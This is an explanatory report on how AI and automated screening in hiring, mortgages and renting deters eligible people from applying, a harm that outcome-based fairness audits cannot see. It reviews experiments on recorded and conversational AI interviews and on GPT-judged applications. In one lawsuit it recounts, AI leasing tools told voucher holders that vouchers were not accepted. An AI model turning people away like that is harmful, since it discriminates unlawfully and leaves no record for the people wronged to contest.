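# Harms from AI gatekeeping that never show up in outcome data

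## What outcome data record and whom they leave out

Employers, lenders and public agencies use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit. Some of this software uses machine learning, for example to score a CV, a recorded interview or a credit file. Other tools are much simpler, such as an online form that closes after a wrong answer or a search filter over a database of jobseekers. Either kind can act as a gatekeeper, because people have to get past it before anyone considers them.

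Researchers and regulators who check gatekeepers for unfairness mostly use outcome data, meaning records of decisions on submitted applications, such as approvals, rejections and scores. These records can reveal patterns that nobody could establish without them. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and Bana (2026) analysed 4 million job applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of the applications from Black jobseekers went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would produce.

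Still, all 3 million people had applied. The eligible population for a job, loan or benefit is everyone who meets its real requirements, whether or not they apply, and it is usually larger than the pool of applicants. If a gatekeeper deters eligible people from applying, there is no rejection for an auditor to count, and the figures for everyone else can show no sign of a problem.

### From eligibility to decision

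Before an application reaches anyone's database, an eligible person has to hear of the opening, start an application and submit it. The employer, lender or agency then assesses it and decides. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on hiring software, follows an invented jobseeker, JS, along roughly this path. JS is a woman with children and a migration background who wants work in hospitality.

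Her trouble starts well before any employer assesses her. She has few contacts in the local industry, and job advertisements do not reach her. (The survey cites several studies in which advertising platforms, set to maximise clicks or impressions, delivered job ads along lines of gender and race even when the advertiser had designed a neutral campaign.) She finds some openings, but a difficult commute by public transport discourages her from applying. A public employment service then enters her in a shared database. Someone has filled in her profile hastily, so she ranks low in the searches it matches, and most recruiters search for a hospitality degree that she lacks. She then reaches the asynchronous interview, in which an applicant records answers to set questions with no interviewer present. The scoring models cannot process her accent properly and screen her out. A few businesses interview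 her in person, and most of those turn her down.

Most records begin when an application is submitted. An auditor who asked these employers for their outcome data would see the rejections after the recorded interview and the in-person meetings. The data would not include the advertisements she never saw, the openings she passed over, or the searches in which her profile was too far down the list for anyone to open it.

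American mortgage lenders must report applications to the government, so whether a refusal enters the data depends on what counts as an application. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets this out in *§ 1003.2 Definitions*, which covers any oral or written request for a covered loan that follows the lender's own procedures. Lenders need not report a "prequalification request", in which a person only asks whether she would be likely to qualify, even if they handle it through the same process as a full application. The same request may count as an application under a separate rule, which requires lenders to notify people of refusals. So a lender can tell someone that she would not qualify, be required to send her formal notice of it, and add nothing to the mortgage data. The CFPB also excludes inquiries and prequalification requests from its small-business lending data.

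Richardson (2026), in *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*, a study for the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, shows that the refusal rate can hold steady while lending falls. Lenders received 13.5 million mortgage applications in 2025. They refused about 7% of home purchase applications, much the same share as in 2021, but made 35% fewer home purchase loans than in 2021. Richardson argues that would-be buyers who can see that they can't afford current prices and interest rates increasingly do not apply. This is an inference from the fall in applications, since the data do not include people who never applied. It concerns the cost of housing and does not involve automated underwriting.

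In hiring, it is less clear when someone becomes an applicant. Federal guidance from 1979, quoted in FindLaw's *Defining an “Applicant” in the High Tech World* (2004), describes an applicant as someone "who has indicated an interest in being considered" for a job. On a generous reading, that includes a person who asks a recruitment chatbot a question. In 2004 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American law on job discrimination, and three other agencies proposed a narrower test for online recruitment. As the EEOC summarised it, an individual would count only after following the employer's standard procedures for submitting an application. Anyone who gave up halfway through an online form would not have counted. The agencies withdrew the proposal in 2008.

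Even a person who is in the database can be passed over without any record of it. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a city employment agency whose staff search a commercial platform for candidates and send shortlists to employers. The platform searches and ranks profiles, but its vendor did not disclose how the matching works. It returns a subset of profiles for each vacancy, and nobody records whom it left out. None of the roughly 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings in the audit involved a person aged 55 or over, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

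According to Galdón-Clavell, a gap like that means a system has either failed to reach part of its intended population or structurally excluded it, and the totals alone do not show which. Nor can an auditor calculate a selection rate for people over 55, because the file contains none. Comparing only the age groups in the file would therefore not have revealed the gap. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the file with official labour force statistics.

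Experiments that test for discrimination from outside do not solve this problem either. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers fictitious CVs that differ only in, for instance, the name at the top, and compare the replies. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, note that such studies capture only a "thin slice" of a longer process. They cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment, only 13 of which followed candidates as far as a job offer. Correspondence studies also cannot detect reluctance to apply, because the researchers submit every application themselves.

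### Three ways of going missing

Deterrence occurs when an eligible person decides not to apply because of how applications are judged or what applying may lead to. For example, a jobseeker with a speech impairment might read that software will score a recorded interview, expect it to mark her down for short answers, and close the page without applying.

Abandonment happens later, when a person starts an application and stops before anyone has decided it. For example, a couple applies for a mortgage and never sends the remaining paperwork. American mortgage data capture this because lenders report applications they closed as incomplete and applications the borrower withdrew. Richardson groups both under "fallout", together with loans that the lender approved and the borrower declined, so the category is wider than abandonment. An employer that keeps only finished applications has no equivalent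 figure, and it cannot tell from its files who quit partway through the form and who never visited the site.

Exclusion before the record happens when a tool turns a person away before an application exists. The clearest example comes from renting. In September 2023 Open Communities, an Illinois housing advocacy group, and the renter Elizabeth Richardson sued the property manager Harbor Group Management, the software firm PERQ and others. They alleged that AI leasing tools told people who asked about housing vouchers (public rent subsidies) that no vouchers were accepted. Illinois law forbids landlords to discriminate by source of income. According to WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers*, a six-month investigation by Open Communities had found more than 100 automated replies that turned such people away.

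In a settlement, the defendants agreed not to refuse applicants solely because of their source of income and to be monitored by Open Communities for two years. A review of the landlord's decisions on rental applications would have found little wrong, since the plaintiffs say the voucher holders never reached the application stage. The case emerged because one of them complained and an outside group investigated further. The software delivered the refusals, but the complaint describes a ban on vouchers that a leasing agent could also have enforced by phone, though more slowly.

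People are also missing from outcome data for reasons that fit none of these descriptions. JS did not apply for some jobs because she had never heard of them, not because anything had deterred her. Researchers on public benefits have long studied this mixture of reasons as non-take-up, which means that eligible people do not receive a benefit, usually because they have not claimed it. *What is the Non Take-up of Social Benefits?* (Warin, 2014) lists reasons ranging from lack of awareness to indifference and outright rejection of the system. A low number of applications from a group is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove that a gatekeeper deterred anyone.

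### What the usual test measures

The standard check for unfairness in hiring compares groups by selection rate, the share of applicants whom the employer selects. An auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. Under a rule of thumb in American federal guidelines from 1978, in the text published by the EEOC (2024), a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines' legal standing is now uncertain, since the Justice Department has called them unconstitutional and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in AI selection tools, and auditors in other countries borrow the threshold. Galdón-Clavell used it in Barcelona while noting that neither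 EU nor Spanish law contains such a number.

Both quantities have applicants in the denominator, so they leave out eligible people who never applied. Two other rates include them. The application rate is the share of the eligible population that applies, and the access rate is the share that the employer selects.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible for a type of job. Four hundred of each apply, and the employer hires everyone who meets a fixed standard, 100 men and 100 women. For both groups, the selection rate is 25% of applicants and the access rate is 10% of those eligible, so the impact ratio is 1.00. The employer then introduces a new screening tool. Men apply as before, but only 240 women apply.

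The next audit result depends on which 160 women stopped applying. If they were typical of the women who used to apply, the employer selects 60 of the remaining 240. That is still 25%, so the impact ratio stays at 1.00 and the tool passes. But the employer now selects 6% of eligible women and 10% of eligible men, so women's access rate has dropped to 0.6 of men's.

If the women who left were mostly weaker candidates, the employer might select 84 of the remaining 240. Women's selection rate would then rise to 35% against 25% for men, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.71, with men as the group below the threshold. The tool would appear to harm men, even though the same 100 men got jobs as before and 16 fewer women did. A significance test would not reveal the mistake, because a gap that large in samples like these would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

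The table adds two cases. In one, the women who leave are mostly strong candidates. In the other, the tool attracts women, and 560 apply.

| Case | Women applying | Women selected | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio | Women's access rate | Women's access ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 400 | 100 | 25% | 1.00 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Typical candidates leave | 240 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 | 6% | 0.60 |
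| Mostly weaker candidates leave | 240 | 84 | 35% | 0.71 (men lower) | 8.4% | 0.84 |
| Mostly stronger candidates leave | 240 | 30 | 12.5% | 0.50 | 3% | 0.30 |
| More women apply | 560 | 105 | 18.75% | 0.75 | 10.5% | 1.05 |

*In every row 400 men apply and the employer selects 100 of them, so men's selection rate is 25% and their access rate 10%.*

When the stronger candidates leave, the ratio of 0.50 does alert the auditor to a problem, but the auditor would naturally conclude that the tool scores women unfairly. The employer might then spend months adjusting a scoring model that treats every applicant correctly. The last row shows the reverse case, in which the tool brings in 160 extra women, five of whom get jobs they would not otherwise have had, and fails the four-fifths test as a result.

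One identity accounts for every row:

access rate = application rate × selection rate

It holds by definition, because selected ÷ eligible equals (applicants ÷ eligible) × (selected ÷ applicants). Dividing the women's version by the men's gives the comparison between groups:

women's access ÷ men's access = (women's application rate ÷ men's) × (women's selection rate ÷ men's)

If typical candidates leave, women's access relative to men's is 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6. If weaker ones leave, it is 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84. The impact ratio reflects only the second factor, the selection ratio. (When women have the higher selection rate, the impact ratio is the inverse of that factor, so 1.4 becomes 0.71.) With an application ratio of 0.6, an employer could satisfy the four-fifths rule with a selection ratio of exactly 0.8 and still leave women with 0.48 of men's access.

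The example uses a fixed bar for simplicity, but the results change little without one. If the employer instead has exactly 200 places and picks men and women at the same rate from the 640 applicants, 125 men and 75 women get jobs. The impact ratio is still 1.00 and the access ratio still 0.6, but 25 men now get jobs because of the women's absence.

The federal guidelines allow for this difficulty. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact where an employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group, and a larger gap need not count where special recruiting has made the pool atypical. But the arithmetic doesn't provide the number of eligible people. The example assumed 1,000, whereas an auditor has to estimate the number from surveys, labour statistics or an experiment.

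### When a missing application is a harm

The 160 missing women should not all be counted as harmed. If those who left were typical candidates, 40 would have been selected and 120 would have gone to some trouble for nothing. If they were weaker candidates, 16 would have been selected and 144 would not. An employer could argue that everyone benefits when a tool leads people with poor prospects to spend their time on something else, and for some of those people that is right.

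It helps to look at what a person weighs up. Roughly speaking, she applies if

p × V > c + q × L

where p is her chance of success, V is what the job, loan or benefit is worth to her, c is the cost of applying, q is the chance that the process treats her badly and L is what she would lose if it did. Economists model the decision to claim a benefit in a similar way. The formula flatters most people's actual reasoning, but it separates four situations that look identical in the records.

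Some eligible people decide not to apply after reading an accurate description of a job. A nurse might learn that a post involves permanent night shifts and decide that she would rather not work them. Because she is eligible, her absence lowers the application rate, but it is hard to say that anyone has wronged her. However, Fabris and colleagues warn that choices which look individual often follow wider patterns. Women, for example, tend to restrict their job search to a smaller area, which may reflect who looks after the children. A decision can be well informed and still be a response to unfair circumstances. The unfairness then lies largely outside the gatekeeper, though an employer that wants to hire the nurse may be able to change the shifts.

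In other cases a person underestimates p. Fabris and colleagues report that job descriptions with unrealistic requirements discourage people who lack one or more of them, possibly more so among vulnerable groups. If a candidate whom the employer would have chosen stays away for this reason, both lose out because of a false belief. How far the employer is to blame depends on where the belief came from. The employer is largely to blame if its own advertisement demanded five qualifications and the job needs three. It is less to blame if the candidate picked up a rumour about hiring algorithms online, although it may be the only party able to correct the rumour easily.

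The cost c can also differ between people who have the same chance of success. A recorded interview takes little effort for someone with a quiet room, a recent laptop and a good connection, but much more for someone who shares a bedroom or needs a screen reader that the platform does not support. Such a person may judge her chances correctly and still find the application not worth the effort. Better information will not persuade her to apply, because she has made no error. The harm is the extra burden, and it is most serious where the burden has nothing to do with the job.

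Other people stay away because they correctly expect the process to treat them badly. The jobseeker with the speech impairment is one of them if the scoring model does penalise short answers. Fabris and colleagues describe this risk, along with the risk that models misread the eye contact of candidates with impaired sight. The absence of such people is evidence of a fault in the tool, but it also hides the fault, because an auditor who tests the model on past applicants will find few people like them.

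It is important to distinguish a justified fear from a mistaken belief because they call for opposite remedies. Reassurance helps someone who wrongly thinks that a tool will mark her down. But if her fear is justified, reassurance exposes her to the treatment she had avoided, even though the application rate rises and the access gap may narrow slightly.

The formula also omits the fact that people who stay away have no decision to appeal. A refused borrower can show a lawyer or a regulator a dated refusal, often with a stated reason. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of a rejected jobseeker. A person who never applied has no such record and may not know that there was anything to complain about.

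## Automated interviews and the applicants who stop

Abandonment is easier to count at the interview stage than in most other parts of hiring, because the employer has a list of the people it invited. The list does not show why some of them never turned up, or how many would have dropped out whatever the next step was. Some will have found another job, for example. To separate those people from the ones an interview puts off, someone has to randomly assign similar applicants to different next steps.

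Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, did this with real vacancies. The four economists advertised for programmers, web designers and content creators on American job boards from April 2024, on behalf of an organisation that was recruiting. They received 3,296 applications, each with a CV and a short form. Every applicant then got an email saying they had passed the first screening stage and giving them a next step, which was assigned at random.

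A control group of 667 people only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested. Another 94 had to book and attend a live interview on Zoom. The remaining 2,535 were invited to an asynchronous interview with five standard questions, a minute to practise each one and up to two minutes to record the answer. The Zoom interviewer read out the same questions and had instructions not to depart from them. *The Supply Effects of Additional Screening in Recruitment* (Avery, 2024), the plan registered before the trial, identifies the platform for the recorded interviews as Hirevue, which many large American companies use.

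In the control group, 85% clicked the link. Of those invited to a live interview, 68% took part, and only 40% of those invited to a recorded one completed it. The rate for recorded interviews was 45 percentage points below the control group's, which means the employer lost about 53% of the people who would otherwise have carried on, or roughly 1,140 people on 2,535 invitations. Reminder emails made no detectable difference.

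The 45-point gap is larger than what an employer would lose by switching from ordinary interviews to recorded ones, because any interview takes longer than a click. The comparison with Zoom is fairer and shows a gap of 28 points. The Zoom group had only 94 people, so the 68% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The registered plan included a warning that this group might be too small. Even the bottom of that range, about 59%, is well above 40%.

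All of these people had already applied, so the trial measures abandonment but cannot show how many people would have ignored the advertisement if it had mentioned a recorded interview.

### Who dropped out

An employer might not mind losing half its applicants if they were the weaker half. Avery and colleagues checked whether they were, using several rough measures of quality, including education, experience, a commercial CV-scoring tool and the job titles applicants listed on LinkedIn about a year later.

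| Applicants | Control (click only) | Live interview | Recorded interview | Drop from control to recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 68% | 40% | 45 points |
| College degree or above | 87% | 67% | 41% | 46 points |
| Postgraduate degree | 88% | 77% | 41% | 47 points |
| Most experienced 10% | 89% | 78% | 36% | 53 points |
| Top 10% by CV score | 92% | 71% | 44% | 47 points |
| Managerial job title or above | 77% | 85% | 38% | 38 points |

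*The live column covers 94 people in all, so its lower rows rest on very few.*

According to the paper's summary of results, recorded interviews deter "the most qualified job-seekers". They do, but the best-qualified applicants left at about the same rate as everyone else. The drop was somewhat larger for the most experienced applicants and somewhat smaller for managers. The employer lost about half of its best candidates along with half of the rest. This resembles the earlier example in which typical candidates leave and the tool still passes.

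Among people invited to a recorded interview, men were 5.1 percentage points more likely than women to complete it (p = 0.01; chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred trials). In the control group, women were slightly more likely than men to continue, but the difference was not statistically significant. Compared with the control group, the recorded interview reduced women's completion by about 7 points more than men's, though the evidence for this figure is weaker (p = 0.055).

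Avery and colleagues found no similar pattern by race when they compared the recorded interview's effect on White and Asian applicants with its effect on applicants from groups under-represented in the technology industry, who were mainly Black and Hispanic.

### Was it the recording or the AI?

A recorded interview scored by AI differs from a live one in at least two ways. Applicants have nobody to talk to, and software judges their answers. Three of the four economists had studied AI assessment on its own in an earlier experiment. This time they varied both the recording and the assessor. Half of the people invited to a recorded interview learned that AI would assess it, and the other half learned that the hiring team would. Within each half, some had to record video and others only audio.

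With audio and a human assessor, 44% of applicants completed the interview, 41 points fewer than in the control group. Asking for video lowered completion by 6 points (p = 0.003). Telling applicants that AI would judge them lowered it by 3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.17). With both video and AI, completion was 49 points below the control group. Most of the drop therefore came from the recording format, and at most a small part came from the AI.

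The AI may still have had an effect. With samples of this size, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about one. The figure also includes people who didn't read the email closely enough to learn who would assess them. Some people who were told a human would listen to their recording may not have believed it, in which case the comparison understates how much AI assessment puts people off.

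The effect may also depend on when people learn about the AI. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a Stanford working paper, researchers randomly varied what they told 4,562 jobseekers about how they would be matched with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower when they disclosed that AI would do the matching than when they said humans would, or did not say. For interviews, a three-point drop from a completion rate of just over 40% is a loss of only about 7%. The two results are not directly comparable because matching and interviews are different stages. But people who have already sent a CV have shown some commitment to the job, so learning about the AI may put off fewer of them.

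### Why a recording puts people off

To find out what applicants dislike, Avery and colleagues ran a separate study with 606 people from Prolific, an online research panel. All had skills relevant to one of the three jobs and said they would apply for it if they were looking for work. Half imagined being invited to a recorded video interview and half to a live one. On a scale from 0 to 10, the recorded-interview group rated their likelihood of completing the interview at 8.01 and the live-interview group at 8.77.

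Participants then answered questions about the employer and the process, and were paid for accurate guesses on some of them. Those with the recorded interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, while those with the live interview thought it had invited 21%, so the recorded group expected more competition. They also rated the process less fair (6.64 out of 10, compared with 7.84). The two groups expected much the same wage, working conditions, and time and effort. A standard measure of comfort with new technology did not significantly predict willingness to complete the interview.

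In terms of the earlier formula, this suggests that people stopped because they saw a lower chance of success (p) or a higher risk of bad treatment (q), not because the interview was more work (c). The study also supports the point about competition. Participants' stated likelihood of completing the interview averaged 6.49 when they learned that the employer had invited 75% of applicants, and 8.48 when they learned that it had invited 3%. This gap is more than twice the one between recorded and live interviews.

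Avery and colleagues conclude that employers could keep more applicants by being more selective before the interview and making this clear. That seems sensible, provided the message is true. Recorded interviews appeal to employers partly because they make it cheap to interview almost everyone, so applicants who suspect that almost everyone was invited will often be right. In the trial, every applicant received the email saying they had passed the first stage, so the competition was stiffer than the Prolific participants guessed.

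The evidence on why applicants stop is much weaker than the evidence on how many do. The Prolific participants were imagining an invitation, and few said they would ignore it, whereas 60% of the real applicants did not complete the recorded interview. Someone who dislikes being recorded may also rate the process as unfair for that reason, so the link between perceived fairness and completion could run in either direction. The 2026 paper does not report two measures that were in the registered plan. A survey of people who dropped out would have given more direct evidence of their reasons, and a record of who clicked the link in each group would have separated those who never opened the interview from those who gave up partway through.

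### What an audit of the completed interviews would find

Professional recruiters and the platform's AI each scored the completed interviews, and 1,019 of these form the main sample. The AI used only the transcripts, without voice, video or CV. It scored women about 0.19 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did, and applicants from under-represented minorities about 0.21 higher. If an employer had shortlisted the top quarter, the AI's list would have been 48% male and the recruiters' list 63% male. Under-represented minorities would have made up 37% of the AI's list and 30% of the recruiters'.

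An auditor who looked only at these interviews would have found no sign that the process disadvantaged women. Men made up 59% of the sample. The AI shortlisted roughly one man in five and nearly one woman in three, an impact ratio of about 0.65, which puts men below the four-fifths threshold. The recruiters shortlisted women at a lower rate than men, but the ratio of about 0.84 passes.

Neither ratio includes the people who stopped. Women were about 0.88 times as likely as men to finish a recorded interview. Multiplying this figure by each selection ratio, as for the access rate, accounts for them. For the recruiters' shortlist, 0.88 × 0.84 gives about 0.74, so a process that passes the four-fifths rule would fail it if the auditor counted from the invitation. For the AI's shortlist, the women's rate would still be about 1.35 times the men's. These are rough calculations from published percentages,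 and they describe hypothetical shortlists. But they suggest that the AI assessor was the part of the process that favoured women, and that the loss came before scoring, so an audit of scores would miss it.

There is little sign that women left because they expected the software to be biased against them, since the gap between men and women was no wider when AI was the assessor than when a human was. If they did expect this, they were mistaken in this case, at least relative to how the recruiters would have judged them.

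An employer could reasonably prefer the AI's scores on other grounds, since Avery and colleagues found that those scores predicted who would have a new job or role a year later better than the recruiters' scores did. A tool can therefore be good at ranking the people who finish an interview even if the interview drives away half of those who might have done well in it.

### A longer interview with an AI that talks back

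Some newer systems hold a conversation instead of recording answers to fixed questions. Hirevue (2026) launched its own voice-based AI interviewer in June. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with an earlier conversational system, in which the completion rate was even lower. The researchers worked with micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of them.

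About 37,000 people applied through LinkedIn for a junior software developer job. Researchers randomly sent 70% of them to an AI interview and the rest to conventional CV screening. The AI interview took 30 to 40 minutes, adapted its questions to the candidate and included a short coding task. Thirty-five candidates from each route then had a final interview with a person who did not know how they had been selected. Of those who came through the AI interview, 54% passed, compared with 34% of those selected by CV.

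Only about a quarter of the people invited to the AI interview completed it. The figure was 24% of some 23,000 people in the first version of the paper, from July 2025, and is 25% of about 25,500 in the latest version, which has a new title. This loss is much bigger than in the Hirevue trial but harder to interpret, because applicants in the CV group had no interview to skip at that stage and so provide no baseline. The 19,000 or so who did not finish include people put off by the AI, people put off by the interview's length, and people who had lost interest in a job that took a few minutes to apply for.

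The versions also differ on whether the people who dropped out were weaker. The first version's introduction reported that their later success in finding work did not differ statistically from that of people who finished, and that there was little evidence of the AI interview deterring good applicants. Further on, the same version reported that those who dropped out did substantially worse, which is hard to reconcile with the introduction. The latest version reports a difference, with 16.0% of those who dropped out listing a new job on LinkedIn five months later, compared with 21.1% of those who completed the AI interview and failed it.

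Yet the latest version does not conclude that applicants who dropped out were less skilled. Aka and colleagues used the completed interviews to predict how well each applicant would have done. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that applicants with a better predicted chance of passing were no more or less likely to finish. All the applicant characteristics they observed together explained less than 1% of the variation in who finished. They suggest that completion may reflect motivation or a willingness to put up with the burdens of applying, but say they cannot tell which from their data. The first version instead suggested a dislike of algorithms or the value of people's time as explanations. It also found that women were slightly more likely than men to drop out, by about 1.5 points, with gender inferred from first names.

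The interview also took time from the applicants who stayed. Roughly 6,400 people spent about 40 minutes each on it, or some 4,170 hours in total, and nearly all of them failed. The researchers estimate that the recruiters' workload fell from 160 hours to 82, which means applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour the company saved. Outcome data would include the rejections but not these hours.

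### When applicants can choose

A much larger trial found little sign that an AI interviewer drove people off. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports on a trial with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Of the 70,884 applications the firm received, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned about 60% of these to an AI voice agent and 20% to a human recruiter, and let applicants choose in the remaining 20%. The AI identified itself at the start of the call and said that a human recruiter would make the decision.

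In about 5% of the AI interviews with transcripts, the applicant ended the conversation because they did not want to talk to an AI, and in another 7% the system failed. Even so, 9.7% of all applications assigned to the AI led to a job offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a human, and the AI group was also more likely to start work and to stay for a month. These percentages include everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they finished the interview, so the AI group's higher rates already account for any offers lost to refusals and technical failures.

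Applicants who answered a survey were about as satisfied with the AI as with human recruiters. Those interviewed by the AI found the conversation less natural, but 3.3% of them reported feeling discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. The survey is weaker evidence than the data on job offers because only 14% of recipients responded.

When people had a choice, 78% picked the AI, probably in part because it could interview them at any time, including straight away. The way the firm offered the choice may also have helped, since the AI phoned people who had not yet decided, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted.

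Those who chose a human scored a little higher on the tests that followed the interview. Their average was 3.37 out of 6 for language, against 3.14 for those who chose the AI, and 49.8 out of 100 for analytical skills, against 47.5. These comparisons include only people who stayed long enough to take the tests. Jabarian and Henkel therefore also compared people who chose an interviewer with people who had been assigned the same kind. The pattern pointed the same way, but three of the four differences were no longer significant once they added controls. (These figures date from August 2025, and Jabarian and Henkel have since revised the paper. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.)

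Even a modest difference could be useful to an employer. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi developed using data from the trial. If employers ignore which interviewer people choose, workers gain and employers lose, because applicants pick the format that makes them look better. If employers take the choice into account without telling anyone, they hire more accurately, but weaker applicants do worse than they would under random assignment. They still lose out when everyone knows that employers consider the choice. These are predictions from a model, and in the trial itself the recruiters handling remote applications could not see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned to it.

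Applicants also got the choice only after applying and passing an initial screening, so the 78% describes people who already wanted an interview with this firm. It excludes people who saw the advertisement but didn't apply.

### Why the studies disagree about who leaves

The results seem to conflict about which applicants leave. In the Hirevue trial, strong and weak candidates left at similar rates. In the micro1 experiment, the people who left later found fewer jobs, while in the Philippines the people who avoided the AI had slightly better test scores.

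Part of the explanation is that the studies compare different people. Avery and colleagues compared similar applicants who faced different next steps, which isolates the effect of the interview. Aka and colleagues compared people who finished an interview with people who did not, and the second group includes both people the interview put off and people who would have dropped out anyway. In the Hirevue trial, 60 of every 100 people invited to a recorded interview did not finish it. Judging by the control group, about 15 of those 60 would have dropped out even if the next step had been a single click.

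This mixture can make the people who leave look weaker even if none of those the interview drives away are weak. Suppose that 25 out of 100 invited applicants finish, and 21% of those find a new job within a few months. Of the 75 who leave, 40 were never looking very seriously, and only 12% of them find one. The interview put off the other 35, who are as employable as those who finished, and 21% of them find jobs too. The rate for all 75 is then about 16%, which is almost what Aka and colleagues observed. The split between 40 and 35 is invented, and the real one is unknown, but the example shows how their result is compatible with an interview that drives away good candidates.

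The measures of quality also differ. A CV score reflects past experience, a language test reflects one skill that call centres need, and finding a job within five months depends partly on how hard someone looks. The Prolific study found no significant link between people's other job prospects and their willingness to complete a recorded interview, so it does not support the explanation that strong candidates have less patience because they have better alternatives.

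PSG interviewed nearly everyone who applied, whether the interviewer was the AI or a recruiter, so an invitation from the AI gave applicants no reason to think they faced more competition. The AI also replied to them and was often available sooner than a recruiter. Applicants recording answers for Hirevue got no response as they spoke, and may have suspected that hundreds of others were doing the same. None of the three trials compared a recorded interview directly with a conversational AI, so the Philippine and Hirevue results are each a poor guide to the effects of the other format.

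## Two experiments with opposite findings on being judged by AI

In the Hirevue trial, telling applicants that AI would judge them lost the employer few interviews compared with asking for a recording at all. Two other experiments involved no recording and varied only who would judge a written application. When women knew AI would do the judging, they became less willing to apply in one experiment and more willing to finish an application in the other. Men became less willing in both, so the findings conflict only for women, but that conflict matters to an employer who wants to know whether AI assessment will widen or narrow a gender gap in who applies.

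### A sure £4 or a chance of £16

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment with 1,191 people in the UK, about half of them women. Participants added pairs of two-digit numbers in one-minute rounds. They then wrote a short application for an imaginary job doing the same sums, in which they described their motivation and strategy and guessed how many sums they had got right.

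Next they decided whether to apply. Anyone who applied would get £16 if their application ranked first in a group of four, and nothing otherwise. Anyone who didn't apply would get £4. Applying therefore paid more, on average, for people with a better than one-in-four chance of coming first.

Each participant made this decision four times, in random order, once for each way of judging the applications. The final scores came from another participant acting as the employer, from OpenAI's GPT-4o (called ChatGPT in the instructions), from the human after seeing GPT's scores, or from GPT after seeing the human's. At most one decision counted for payment, so participants gained nothing by varying their decisions to spread risk.

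The evaluators scored every application, including those of people who took the £4, so a participant's chance of coming first didn't depend on who else applied. The researchers also knew how the people who chose not to apply would have done, which employers almost never know.

| Who gives the final score | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| Human, after seeing GPT's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
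| GPT, after seeing the human's score | 29.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Overall, about 12% fewer people (46) applied when GPT judged alone than when a human did. The decline was statistically significant for women (p = 0.010) and barely significant for men (p = 0.048).

When a human decided after advice from GPT, the application rate was only 1.5 percentage points lower than when a human decided alone, a difference that could easily be chance. It was 2.8 points lower when GPT decided after advice from a human (p = 0.010), and 3.9 points lower when GPT decided alone. Irlenbusch and colleagues argue that a legal requirement for human involvement, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, doesn't remove people's reluctance to apply. That is a fair conclusion when the human only advises, but most of the reluctance disappears when the human makes the final decision, and the rest may be chance.

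### Did AI put women off more than men?

Irlenbusch and colleagues describe the effect of AI as stronger for women. Women's applications fell by 4.6 points and men's by 3.2, but the paper doesn't test whether the two declines differ. Based on the published p-values, the 1.4-point difference has a margin of error of almost 5 points either way (p is roughly 0.55). GPT attracted 27 fewer women and 19 fewer men than the human did, so the claim is based on a difference of eight people. Women's application rate was 1.01 times men's with the human and 0.96 times with GPT.

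Irlenbusch and colleagues also divide participants by their taste for competition. Before writing their applications, participants chose how to be paid for a round of sums. They could take 40p per correct answer or enter a contest that paid the best of four people £1.60 per correct answer and the others nothing. About 37% of men and 31% of women chose the contest, and the researchers call them competitive.

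| Group | Applied to human | Applied to GPT | Fewer applicants | Score expected from GPT | Actual score from GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-competitive women (406) | 23.4% | 19.2% | 17 | 5.86 | 6.24 |
| Competitive women (184) | 55.4% | 50.0% | 10 | 6.51 | 6.16 |
| Non-competitive men (379) | 20.3% | 15.8% | 17 | 5.94 | 4.86 |
| Competitive men (222) | 55.0% | 54.1% | 2 | 6.76 | 4.71 |

*Scores run from 1 to 10. The application rates for competitive men follow from the published totals.*

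In Irlenbusch and colleagues' detailed figures, non-competitive men applied less often than non-competitive women, and the men's rate fell slightly more. Yet their summary describes non-competitive women as the group most likely to be deterred by AI and the group that applies least often. The eight extra women came entirely from the competitive group, where the decline was not significant by itself (p = 0.11).

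Human evaluators gave all four groups nearly the same average score, between 6.6 and 6.8. GPT gave both groups of women more than 6 and both groups of men less than 5. Non-competitive women had the highest GPT average and were the only group to expect a lower score from GPT than they got. GPT marked women slightly lower than the human evaluators did, but it marked men much lower, and only rank counted. As with the recorded interviews, the women who avoided the AI were avoiding an assessor that was more favourable to women, relative to men, than people were.

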